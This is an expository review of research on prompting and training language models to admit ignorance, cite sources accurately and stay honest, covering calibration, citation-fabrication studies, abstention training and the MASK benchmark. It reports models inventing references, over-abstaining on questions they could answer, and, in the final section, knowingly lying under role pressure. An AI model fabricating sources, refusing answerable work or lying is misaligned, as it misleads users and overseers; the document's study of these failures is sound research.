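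The estimate has to be calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right but is 90% confident about every one. At t = 0.75 it follows the rule by answering them all, and scores 60 − 40 × 3 = −60. A second model is equally accurate overall, but correctly estimates a 90% chance of being right on 50 of the questions and a 30% chance on the rest. It answers only the first 50, gets 45 right and 5 wrong, and scores 45 − 5 × 3 = 30. Both models follow the rule, so the difference in scores comes from their confidence estimates.

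Moon asked the models in a fresh chat whether their own answers were correct and used the probability of "True" as a measure of confidence. A program then gave the answer only if this confidence exceeded a threshold t. At t = 0.75, the program scored about −0.4 points per question with the raw probabilities, much worse than if it had never answered. After Moon adjusted the probabilities to match how often such answers had been right, it scored slightly above zero. The adjustment mostly preserved the ranking of the answers, so the improvement came mainly from better calibration.

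At t = 0.5, the cautious prompt also produced far fewer correct answers than the adjusted program. With the reply line in the prompt, the small models answered only 7 of every 100 questions, about 6 of them correctly. The program answered 46, with about 33 right and 13 wrong, and scored clearly higher for all 12 models. At t = 0.75, however, Moon found no clear difference between the prompt and the program.

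A good score doesn't prove that a model is following the rule either. OLMo 2 32B, a larger model, scored 0.33 points per question at t = 0.75 with the rule alone, far better than if it had abstained on every question. Yet it abstained on 40% of the questions at t = 0.5 and on 37% at t = 0.9, so it can't have been adjusting how often it abstained to the stated penalty for an error.

Calibration may not carry over from one kind of question to another. Moon adjusted the probabilities using TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and then applied the program to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. The program answered too often, and at t = 0.75 it again scored worse than a model that always abstains.

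## Orders to cite sources

Adding "cite your sources" to a prompt is appealing because readers can look up the sources a model names, even though they cannot check how confident it was in its answer. The instruction's effect depends on whether the model has only its memory, has a document in its input, or can search the web.

Suppose a doctor asks how far to lower a patient's blood pressure after a stroke and wants sources. A model working from memory has no stored articles to consult, only its trained weights. It generates a reference piece by piece like any other text, starting with a surname, then a year and title that fit it. If many training documents cite the article, the most likely pieces form the real reference. If few do, the model still produces a surname common in stroke research, a plausible title and a leading journal. Because references follow regular patterns, an invented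 one looks as tidy as a real one.

If the doctor attaches a hospital guideline, the software puts the guideline's text into the model's input, often as numbered passages. The model can then copy a sentence or a passage number, and anyone can check it against the original.

When a model can search the web, it first writes a query. The software sends the query to a search engine and adds the resulting titles, addresses and extracts to the model's input. The model may open some of the pages before it writes an answer with addresses attached. It can copy these addresses from the search results, but it can also still write them from memory. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) calls addresses written from memory "parametric citations" and notes that outsiders can identify them only approximately. A model can also corrupt a reference while processing search results, as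 *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) points out, so connecting it to a database does not solve the problem.

### Four questions about one citation

A reader can ask whether a cited source exists, whether the citation gives its details correctly, whether the source supports the claim, and whether the claim is true.

In May 2025 a defence lawyer in a federal court in Pennsylvania cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a 2007 decision of the state's Superior Court. According to the lawyer's brief, the decision emphasized that people who sue for defamation must show exactly what the defamatory statement was and where it came from. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) uses this citation as an example of misrepresentation. The case exists and can be found from the volume, page, court and year cited. But the decision contains nothing about identifying the defamatory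 words in a complaint, so it doesn't support the claim. The claim could still be true, because another court may have set that rule.

Software that checks whether a case's name matches its volume and page number would accept this citation. It would catch a different error from the same study, in which a model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" with a volume and page number that belong to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

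A model can also accurately cite and describe a real paper that its journal has retracted. *AI misuse of retracted literature* examines how three chatbots handle such papers in stem cell research.

### "According to Wikipedia"

In 2023 researchers at Johns Hopkins University tested whether naming a source makes a model draw on what it remembers of that source. Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, added sentences such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to factual questions. The models had no access to search. The researchers then measured how much of each answer matched Wikipedia word for word, using a score they called QUIP:

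QUIP = (25-character strings in the answer that also occur in the reference text) / (all 25-character strings in the answer)

The strings overlap, and each covers about five words. Suppose the reference text contains "The Battle of Hastings took place on 14 October 1066", and a model writes 1067 instead. The model's version contains 28 strings of 25 characters, and only the last includes the wrong digit. The other 27 occur in the reference text, so the false sentence gets a QUIP score of 96%. A true sentence in the model's own words could score close to zero.

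The best prompt told models to use only information "that can be attributed to Wikipedia". It raised ChatGPT's QUIP score on Natural Questions from 32.8% to 37.0%. In most tests across models, the gain was 5% to 15% of the original score, usually a few percentage points, but smaller models gained little or nothing. Telling ChatGPT to use Reddit instead lowered its score to 26.5%, so the source named in the prompt affected its answers.

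The prompt hardly affected accuracy. ChatGPT's share of correct answers rose from 32.9% to 33.9% on Natural Questions and fell from 77.8% to 76.6% on TriviaQA. A prompt that ended with "Here's a direct quote:", without giving the model any text to quote from, lowered accuracy to 27.6% and 70.1%, respectively.

Weller and colleagues also checked 50 answers in each of four QUIP ranges and found falsehoods in about 20% of those in the two lower ranges, 12% in the next and 6% in the highest. This doesn't show that the added sentence prevented falsehoods, because the researchers found that models quote more when asked about well-known subjects, and models also tend to answer those questions correctly. Weller and colleagues caution that grounded text can be wrong. One model, asked to complete Smokey Bear's slogan about preventing forest fires, answered "Only you can remember" and supported this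 with phrases found in Wikipedia.

### Counting invented references

"According to Wikipedia" doesn't require a model to name a particular article. Models often invent references when users ask them to supply some from memory. In a 2023 study cited by *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated.

Newer models still invent references in medicine. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* tested GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 on the intensive care of brain injuries and strokes. Of 300 references, 28.3% matched no existing publication, and 55.0%, including the invented ones, contained at least one error.

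How often a model invents references can depend more on the topic than on how specialized the request is. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, asked GPT-4o for literature reviews on three mental disorders. It invented 6% of its references on major depression, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. It invented 24% of references for specialized requests and 17% for general ones, but with only 176 references this difference could be chance. Of the 33 invented references with a DOI, a permanent identifier for an article, 21 linked to a real but unrelated article, so a working link is poor evidence that a reference is genuine.

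Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave eight successive ChatGPT models 92 requests for legal documents and looked up more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name and reference belonged to different cases. The rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.2% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1. Newer models cite more cases per document and more obscure ones than GPT-3.5 did, which gives them more chances to err. The researchers did not count real cases that don't support the claim they are cited for, like *Blackwell*.

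None of these studies isolates the effect of an instruction. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) told ten models, "Only cite papers you are confident exist", but also told them to list at least eight papers, which can undermine the first instruction. For five of these models, the table gives the share of references that Naser's software could not match to a real paper.

| Model | Strict matching | Looser matching |
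|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29% | 14% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 23% |

Naser's headline figures use strict matching, but the looser figures are probably more accurate. Of 75 references that passed only the looser test, an automated web check found that 71 were genuine. They were mostly real papers with distorted details. Missing database entries can also inflate counts of fabricated references, so *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) argues that checking whether citations exist cannot be used to rank legal AI systems.

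Even the looser rates may understate how often models invent references from memory. When models were asked for recent papers, 74% of the references they gave had no match under strict matching, well above any model's overall rate. This is probably because the overall rates include a task in which models only had to choose papers from a supplied list.

The models had some information about which references were real. References that a model gave in at least two of three runs were genuine 89% of the time, compared with 29% for those that appeared only once. An instruction to cite only when confident could make use of this difference, but the models evidently used it poorly, at least when they had to supply a set number of references. GPT-5-mini had the lowest error rate, but it also gave only about half as many references as most of the others.

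Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, went further and required an exact number of references, with no apologies and no empty lists. Across 13 models, the share of invalid references ranged from 14% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan. A model could not follow this prompt and also admit ignorance, so these figures don't show how models behave when they may decline.

In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) tested models with and without a warning, a comparison that Naser and Xu did not make. They described the facts and legal issues of real American cases and asked models to name the precedents that the courts had cited. In a second run, they added "If you are not certain about the exact legal citation, do not guess" and told the models to say instead that they could not verify the citation.

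With the warning, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's failures in which it gave a definite citation fell from 100% to 62.7%. The rate for Qwen3-14B fell from 89.8% to 69.9%, but the rate for Mistral 7B fell only from 100% to 98.3%. The share of correct citations stayed near zero for all three models.

The warning prevented many wrong citations but didn't help the models find right ones. Because the models gave almost no right answers even without the warning, the test can't show whether they declined in the right cases. The test also counted a real and relevant precedent as a failure if the court had not cited it.

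### Quoting before answering

When a model has a document to work from, Anthropic's developer guide recommends asking it to extract word-for-word quotes before starting the task. One advantage is that a simple program can check whether each quote appears in the document.

Models don't always quote sources exactly. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) had several models pick out parents' concerns from interview transcripts. About 95% of the quotations from DeepSeek-V3.2 appeared word for word in the transcript, but only 47% of those from GPT-5.4 and 41% of those from Gemini 3 Flash did. The last two figures both rose to 59% when the researchers ignored punctuation. The prompt asked for the parent's own words but didn't say the text must be identical, and the test used only ten transcripts, so the results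 are weak evidence about which model is best. They do show that asking for someone's "own words" can produce paraphrases in quotation marks.

The prompt in *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), a system for answering questions about research papers, leaves less room for this. It instructs the model not to paraphrase or add anything, and to return an empty list for any document without relevant information. The empty list serves the same purpose as "I don't know", because a model that must always supply a quotation has to pick one even when none is relevant.

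Software can also enforce exact copying. In *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), once the model begins a quotation, the program allows only words that continue a passage in the source. Between 98% and 100% of the quotations were then exact, while a method without this constraint often misquoted. The answers were no less correct than with that method, but the constraint was useful mainly for making the quotations reliable rather than for making the answers more accurate.

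An exact quotation can still come from the wrong passage. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) had models attach exact passages to their claims. This raised Qwen's score for finding the right passage from 6 to 24 out of 100, but lowered its score for finding the right document from 58 to 49. In one version of the method, Gemma got better at finding the right document and worse at finding the right passage. So the benefit of quoting depends on the model, and these scores don't establish that quoting makes the final answer more accurate.

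Precisely worded instructions do help models check citations. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) used models to judge whether the cited page of a court decision supported a claim. A new prompt told them to look for any quoted words on that page and not to accept a citation just because the topic matched. On one dataset, the models' recall on difficult examples rose by 10 to 28 percentage points. GPT-5 improved by 14 points on citations with a quotation and by 11 on those without, so most of the benefit came from making it compare the claim with the page.

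### Citing what a search found

Search gives a model real addresses to copy, but some of the addresses it cites have never existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested 53,090 web addresses cited by ten systems. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the addresses were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. Some of these pages may have existed without being archived. But none of the dead addresses cited by four OpenAI models had an archived copy, which suggests that these models were making up addresses instead of copying outdated search results.

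Agents that write long research reports apparently invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for ordinary chatbots with search. The 10.7% figure combines two agents with very different rates, 13.3% for Google's and 3.5% for OpenAI's.

The researchers then gave three models a tool that tests whether a web address works. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool gave no clear result for another 10% to 20% of addresses, often because a site blocked it. The smaller GPT-5 nano used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged. A call to the tool leaves a record, unlike a model's claim that it has checked its sources.

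A specialized search system can do better still. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* found that all 47 references from OpenEvidence, a medical search assistant, were verifiable. DeepSeek invented 13 of its 39 references and ChatGPT-4o invented 5 of 33. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented none of its 40, but 34 of them were general mentions of guidelines that a reader could not trace to a particular document. A model can therefore get a low fabrication count by giving references too vague to check.

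Just turning on search may not help. When Xu and colleagues turned on search and step-by-step reasoning together, the average share of invalid references rose from 52.7% to 54.8%, and GPT-5's rose from 42.5% to 59.0%. But they accessed the models through an intermediary, and the search setting may not have given the models the full search systems that the companies offer.

Even when a cited URL is real, the page may not support the claim. A survey of AI search, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), cites an audit from the same year that split answers into 98,020 claims and judged about 11% of them insufficiently supported. According to the survey, errors in retrieving pages and judging claims may affect this figure.

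An error rate of 11% per claim becomes a serious problem in long answers. If each claim independently has an 89% chance of being supported, an answer with six claims has only a 50% chance (0.89⁶) of being fully supported. Results for claims and for whole answers can therefore look very different. On ALCE, an older test of answers with citations, the best systems fully supported only about half of their answers.

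A model can perfectly follow an order to cite sources and still repeat a false claim from an unreliable page. Another audit in the survey found that 71% to 86% of the sources cited by AI assistants were credible, depending on the assistant and the topic.

### Fewer false claims or easier checks

When a model has only its memory to draw on, an order to cite can increase the number of false claims it makes. Each reference makes claims about authors, a title, a journal and a year, and models get author names wrong most often, according to *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026). Naser also ran prompts that told the ten models not to cite anything, and none of the 3,030 replies contained a reference. Leaving out the request for citations would clearly have avoided most of the invented references, but Naser goes too far in concluding that such requests cause the fabrication, because no prompt left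 the models free to cite or not.

A model with a document or a search tool may well make fewer false claims, but most of that benefit comes from the information it receives. The order to cite sources mainly gives readers a place to check each claim. A link to a real page makes a false claim easier to expose, but only if someone opens the page.

Checking is also hard to automate. The best system that Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested was an agent based on GPT-5. It found 84% of the errors they had planted in legal texts, but its overall score implies that around six in ten of its alarms were false. It took an average of 15 steps to check each short excerpt.

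People often don't check references. In a survey of 94 researchers by Xu and colleagues, 77% of peer reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. An audit reported in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* found that one in 277 biomedical papers published in the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a nonexistent paper, up from one in 2,828 in 2023.

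## Training a model to admit ignorance, compared with asking it to

A developer can also train a model to say "I don't know" more often, either on examples of such admissions or by rewarding it for making them. If Kalai and colleagues are right that models guess because training rewards guessing, this training addresses the cause more directly than an instruction does. It also takes much more work. To find out whether the extra work is worthwhile, researchers have to compare the trained model with the original model prompted to admit ignorance, and not every study does so.

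### Training on examples

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer first has to find out what the model doesn't know. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, had Llama 2 Chat answer 8,000 quiz questions from TriviaQA ten times each. In their simplest recipe, a question counted as known if at least one of the ten answers was right. The training example for each known question was one of the model's own right answers, and for each unknown question it was an apology saying that the model could not provide an answer. They trained the model on both kinds of example, since a model that saw only apologies might learn to apologize for everything.

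Another method adds a phrase such as "I'm not completely sure about this" to the answers to questions that the model often gets wrong. A third makes a training example from each of the model's ten sampled answers. If the model correctly names the dwarf in *The Lord of the Rings* three times out of ten, it gets three training examples that name Gimli and seven that decline to answer.

All three recipes treat a wrong answer as a sign of ignorance. Yang and colleagues think this is usually right for quiz questions, and they leave aside the possibility that a model lies. But a model that firmly believes Sydney is the capital of Australia would learn to say it doesn't know. That reply would do less harm than the wrong answer, but it wouldn't match what the model believes.

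The researchers compared these recipes with a prompt telling the 13-billion-parameter model that it was "appropriate to say" it could not answer if it didn't know. They used two main measures. Prudence is the share of questions the changed model declines among those that neither it nor the original model gets right. Over-abstention, which they call over-conservativeness, is the share the changed model declines among those the original model got right.

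In the 100-question example, selective abstention gives a prudence of 60% (24 of 40) and an over-abstention rate of 10% (6 of 60). With random abstention, both are 30%. A large gap between the two therefore means the model is choosing well when to abstain.

| Llama 2 Chat 13B on quiz questions | Prudence | Over-abstention | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| Instruction only | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
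| Trained, simplest recipe | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| Trained to express doubt in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| Trained on all ten samples | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

Even the simplest training method beat the instruction on all three measures. The accuracy figures are slightly inflated, because a reply counts as correct if it contains the right answer next to an apology. The researchers tried only one wording of the instruction. Since small changes in wording had large effects in the experiments by Moon and by Kumaran and colleagues, a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

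The trained models also declined more often on questions unlike those in their training, including some they could probably have answered. Yang and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about scientific literature from 2023, which Llama 2 could not know. The model declined 29% of them with the instruction and 86% after training on all ten samples. On 1,000 questions it almost certainly could answer, it declined 1.5% with the instruction and 9.4% after training. Of the ordinary search questions it had previously got right, it declined 5% with the instruction and 24% after training.

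### Training on terms that do not exist

Labels that describe one model's gaps in knowledge may be wrong for another model. In *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026) avoided this problem by inventing things that no model could know. They collected 676 invented terms, checked that they were missing from three search engines and a large collection of training text, and put them into questions alongside real terms. In the example answers, the model explains the real term and says that the invented one doesn't exist. When a test question asked about the invented "Nano-Sync Fusion Technology", an ordinary model supplied details about it.

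The researchers trained the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B with 100 training settings each. They ran every setting twice, once with ordinary examples only and once with about 13% of those replaced by examples about invented terms, for a total of 800 runs in 400 matched pairs. An earlier summary, *HypoTermInstruct*, reports similar results from 400 runs on the two chat versions.

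The new examples raised Gemma's median score on questions about invented terms by 25 to 26 points, but Llama's by only 0.2 to 1.2. Factual accuracy scores for longer texts rose by less than one point in all four models, and general knowledge scores fell by about 0.3 points. The base versions also lost about two points on a safety test, possibly because the examples taught them to be as helpful as possible whenever they weren't in doubt.

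A lucky choice of settings can't explain Gemma's gain, because there were so many matched pairs. But the training mainly helped with the kind of question it contained, and recognizing invented terms seems to do little to stop a model from inventing details about real people. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel give one example of the training helping with a different kind of question. When asked for a biography of the singer Liam Payne, two versions of a model both called him an actor, but the one trained on invented terms stopped there, while the other made up an acting career. They picked this example from the pair of runs with the largest difference in scores, so it may not be typical.

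Training on invented terms did not make the models much more likely to reject real ones. Explicit refusals on real terms rose by 0.1 to 1.8 points, and the models gave substantive answers more often than before. But the researchers compared their examples with other training data, not with an instruction. A sentence warning that some terms might not exist could have produced part of Gemma's gain with almost no effort.

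### Rewarding admissions of ignorance

In reinforcement learning, the model gives several replies to the same question and a program or a second model scores them, so nobody has to write example answers. Training then makes replies with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a right answer 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1.

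Suppose one of four replies is an abstention and the other three are wrong. The average score is −0.75, so the abstention scores above average and becomes more likely. If the scoring treated abstention as an error, all four replies would get −1, and training would not favour any of them. Now suppose two replies are right, one is wrong and one is an abstention. The average is 0.25, so the abstention becomes less likely. This scoring favours abstention on questions that the model gets wrong more often than right, as a stated threshold of 50% would.

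Wei and colleagues compared models that were only instructed to answer "I don't know" if uncertain with models that were given the same instruction and also trained. They did the training on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested the models on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives averages over all four sets when the models answered from memory. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

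| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Correct among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Plus examples of admissions | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| Plus rewards, abstention scored 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |
| Plus rewards, abstention scored −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction only | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 27% |
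| Plus examples of admissions | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% | 46% |
| Plus rewards, abstention scored 0 | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 59% |
| Plus rewards, abstention scored −1 | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 29% |

When training scored abstention as 0, Llama's wrong answers fell from 53% to about 21%, while its accuracy fell by only one point. Training on examples of admitting ignorance also made Llama much more cautious, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted stayed the same, as it would have if Llama had abstained at random. Qwen did become more selective after training on examples, but it lost more than half of its right answers.

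The advantage of training over the instruction was smaller in a stronger model. On CRAG, this time with web pages in the prompt, training with rewards reduced wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 27.1% to 18.2% for Qwen2.5 32B. This training may therefore add less to a leading commercial model than results from small models suggest.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, found that training lost more right answers for each error it avoided. They gave two small models multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams with the instruction "Answer only if you are certain". Before training, Qwen3 4B got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong. After training that gave 0.3 points for an abstention, it got 48.0% right and 10.3% wrong, losing about one right answer for every error it avoided. Random abstention would have been worse, removing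 more than two right answers for each wrong one.

The score for abstaining can be hard to set. The smaller model, Granite 3.3 2B, abstained on 7% of the questions when an abstention scored −0.25 points, on 78% when it scored 0, and on all of them when it scored 0.3. Jha and colleagues tested only about 100 questions, so differences of a few percentage points could be chance, but chance can't explain a jump this large.

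Rewards also could not reinforce abstention when the model never abstained. On open-ended math problems, Granite almost completely ignored the permission to say "I don't know". Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 46% to 66%, but it still never abstained. The researchers then trained it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know", before applying more reinforcement learning. It then abstained on 39% of the problems. Wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, and right answers fell from 46% to 35%. An instruction can therefore help the training if the model follows it at least occasionally, because this produces some admissions to reward.

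### Better abstention or better answers

A trained model may do better than an instructed one because it has learned when to abstain or because it now answers more questions correctly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, separated these effects. They trained three models using Wei and colleagues' scoring. They also let the original models answer everything and had a separate program withhold the least confident answers, so that each original model answered as many questions as its trained version.

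One version of the program estimated confidence by having the model answer each question several times and measuring how much the answers differed in meaning. The original model had been wrong on 84.6% of the questions this version withheld and on 84.3% of those the trained models declined. Training therefore hadn't made the models any better than this version of the program at choosing which questions to leave unanswered.

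The trained models still made errors on fewer of the questions they attempted than the filtered originals did (26.9% compared with 31.3%), because the training had also corrected more answers than it had made wrong. When Zhang and colleagues trained the models only to answer correctly and added a filter based on their internal activity, the error rate was 26.0%. Training on examples of admitting ignorance gave an error rate of 29.0%, compared with 23.6% for the first filter on an untrained model at the same number of attempted questions.

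A company can run such a filter without training its model to abstain, and can make the filter stricter for medical questions than for trivia, but a chatbot user usually can't do either. The filter has drawbacks too, since it needs either several answers to each question or access to the model's internal activity.

Training gives much less control over how often a model answers. Zhang and colleagues scored abstentions at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 points in separate training runs, but the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine comparisons. In Jha and colleagues' experiments, a smaller change in the abstention score took Granite from rarely abstaining to always abstaining. Developers therefore can't count on a particular reward to produce the level of caution they want.

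### Training a model to state its confidence

A model can also answer every question and say how likely it is to be right, which leaves the decision about what to trust to the user or to other software. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this with the following score:

score = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score is

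p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The expected score is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its chance of being right, p, so exaggerating lowers the score. For example, a model with a 70% chance of being right can expect 0.49 points if it says 70% and 0.40 if it says 100%. With honest confidence, the expected score is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

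The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets, including math, science and trivia. They prompted every version to state its confidence. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers.

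| Qwen2.5 7B | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error | Accuracy, new tasks | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Rewards for right answers | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Rewards for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

Asking the model for its confidence produced nearly useless numbers. Training that rewarded calibration almost eliminated the calibration error on the trained task and roughly halved it on new ones, with little or no loss of accuracy. But the remaining error on new tasks, an average of 21 points, is still large for anyone deciding whether to rely on an answer. The prompted model was also a base model, and one trained to follow instructions might have reported its confidence better.

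### Training that removes the behaviour

Developers often fine-tune a general model on examples from one field, such as law or medicine. This can stop it from admitting ignorance, even if the prompt still asks it to. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on questions paired only with correct answers, it stopped abstaining, and its wrong answers from memory rose from 53% to 75%. Some of the training questions were beyond the model's knowledge, so the examples taught it to give definite answers to such questions.

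In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on general questions, and it then more often made up answers to questions it should have declined. They also trained a simple classifier to tell answerable from unanswerable questions using the original model's internal activity, and it still worked well on the fine-tuned model without adjustment.

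The model also began declining many unanswerable questions again after only 60 updates to its weights on examples of admissions. Both results suggest that it still had an internal signal for such questions but had stopped acting on it. They are weaker evidence that the model knows what it doesn't know, because the unanswerable questions in this experiment rested on false premises. A classifier could recognize an absurd question even if there were no sign of whether the model knows a particular birthday.

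Shi and colleagues then repaired the model without retraining it. They looked for neurons, small units within the network, that mattered for admitting ignorance but had little effect on the new task. They reset these neurons to their earlier values in the layers that fine-tuning had disturbed most, and made small corrections so that they worked with the rest of the network. Across five tests, the average F1 score for identifying unanswerable questions rose from 52 to 73, while accuracy on the new task fell only from 30.7% to 30.3%. Retraining the model on 5,000 examples of admitting ignorance raised the F1 score to 71 but lowered accuracy on the new task to 27.1%.

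Prompting did much worse in the same experiment. When the researchers put sample questions with suitable admissions of ignorance into the prompt, the average F1 score fell from 52 to 26. The score of a model they had fine-tuned on medical questions fell from 57 to 49. They suspect that fine-tuning had weakened the models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt. They did not report results for a plain instruction to say "I don't know", which might have worked better.

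### Four commercial models on one test

Companies rarely publish how they train their models to abstain, but outsiders can compare the results. In autumn 2026 Artificial Analysis reported guessing rates on its AA-Omniscience test of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. If the test still uses the prompt that Jackson and colleagues wrote for it, all four models received the same invitation to admit ignorance, yet GPT-6.2 Astra guessed about fifteen times as often as Gemini 4 Argon.

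Differences in training are the most likely explanation, but these figures can't isolate their effect because GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 ran at maximum reasoning effort, while Gemini 4 Carbon ran at high effort. More reasoning could help a model identify questions it can't answer, or lead it to answer when it should abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a model with more room to reason abstained no more often on unanswerable questions, and sometimes less often. Running each model at several effort levels would show how much of the difference comes from this setting.

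A higher guessing rate doesn't always mean more wrong answers. Suppose one model answers 80% of the questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest, while another answers 50% correctly and guesses on 30% of the rest. The first gives about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions and the second gives 15, even though the first guesses at almost twice the rate.

A company's newer model doesn't necessarily guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is eight points higher than the earlier GPT-6 Astra's, although different effort settings might explain the difference. Anyone who relies on a model to admit ignorance needs to test it again after an update, even if the system prompt stays the same.

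### Costs and transfer

Training a model takes more work than writing an instruction, which takes minutes and adds one sentence to each request. Even the small experiment by Yang and colleagues required 80,000 sampled answers before training could begin. Wei and colleagues used eight H100 processors, along with a 70-billion-parameter model to judge the answers. Mistakes in grading can also become part of the model's behaviour. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge with a simple rule-based program during training, the model learned to abstain on nearly every CRAG question and got none right.

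A developer who switches to a new model can reuse the instruction, though it may work differently with that model. Labels that mark what the old model doesn't know soon go out of date, and can do so even during training, as the model learns or forgets facts.

Training a model to admit ignorance in one subject can also make it decline questions it could answer in another. After Wei and colleagues trained a model on factual questions with examples of admitting ignorance, it declined 91% of the school math problems in another test and got 2% right. With the instruction alone, it had got 83% right. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier work that also found such training hard to transfer between subjects. After reinforcement learning on the same factual questions instead, the model declined 3% of the math problems and got 85% right.

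Researchers have so far put much more effort into improving the training than the instruction they compare it with. Wei and colleagues tried different batch sizes, learning rates and lengths of training, but only one wording for the permission to say "I don't know". Jha and colleagues and Yang and colleagues also each used a single basic instruction. For a fairer comparison, researchers would test many wordings on a separate set of questions, then compare a model given the best wording with the trained model when both answer the same number of questions.

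## Asking and training a model not to lie when it has a reason to

A model can also say something false when it knows the truth. Letting it say "I don't know" doesn't help then, and neither does training it to recognize gaps in its knowledge. If a model knows that a drug failed its trial but is playing the manufacturer's press officer, an instruction to be honest has to outweigh the role. A user's goal or the model's earlier training can similarly lead it to say something false.

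To find out whether an instruction prevents such lies, researchers need to know what the model would say without the pressure.

### One fact, with and without pressure

Ren and colleagues built MASK to make this comparison. Each of its 1,500 examples is about a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. In one conversation, a human-written pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for example because it is drafting a press statement or a grant proposal. In separate conversations, the model gets a neutral question about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no facts, it also gets two indirect questions, which test whether its answers on related matters fit its belief.

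Another model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the claim made under pressure with the tested model's belief. If they differ, the reply counts as a lie. If the tested model's neutral answers contradict each other, it has no clear belief, so its reply can't count as a lie. The true poverty rate is used only for a separate accuracy score. The automatic verdict matched the researchers' hand labels on 86.4% of 150 examples.

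The pressure prompts must not change what the model believes. Ren and colleagues therefore avoided prompts that claim new evidence, since a model might reasonably accept that evidence. They also left out obvious fiction and requests such as "Say that the Moon is made of cheese", because neither would deceive anyone.

Under pressure, Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in 45% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty.

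The researchers also asked GPT-4o about its earlier replies, with a question meant to take it out of its role. Its admissions and denials matched MASK's labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly lied or told the truth. This agreement makes it less likely that MASK was mostly measuring confusion.

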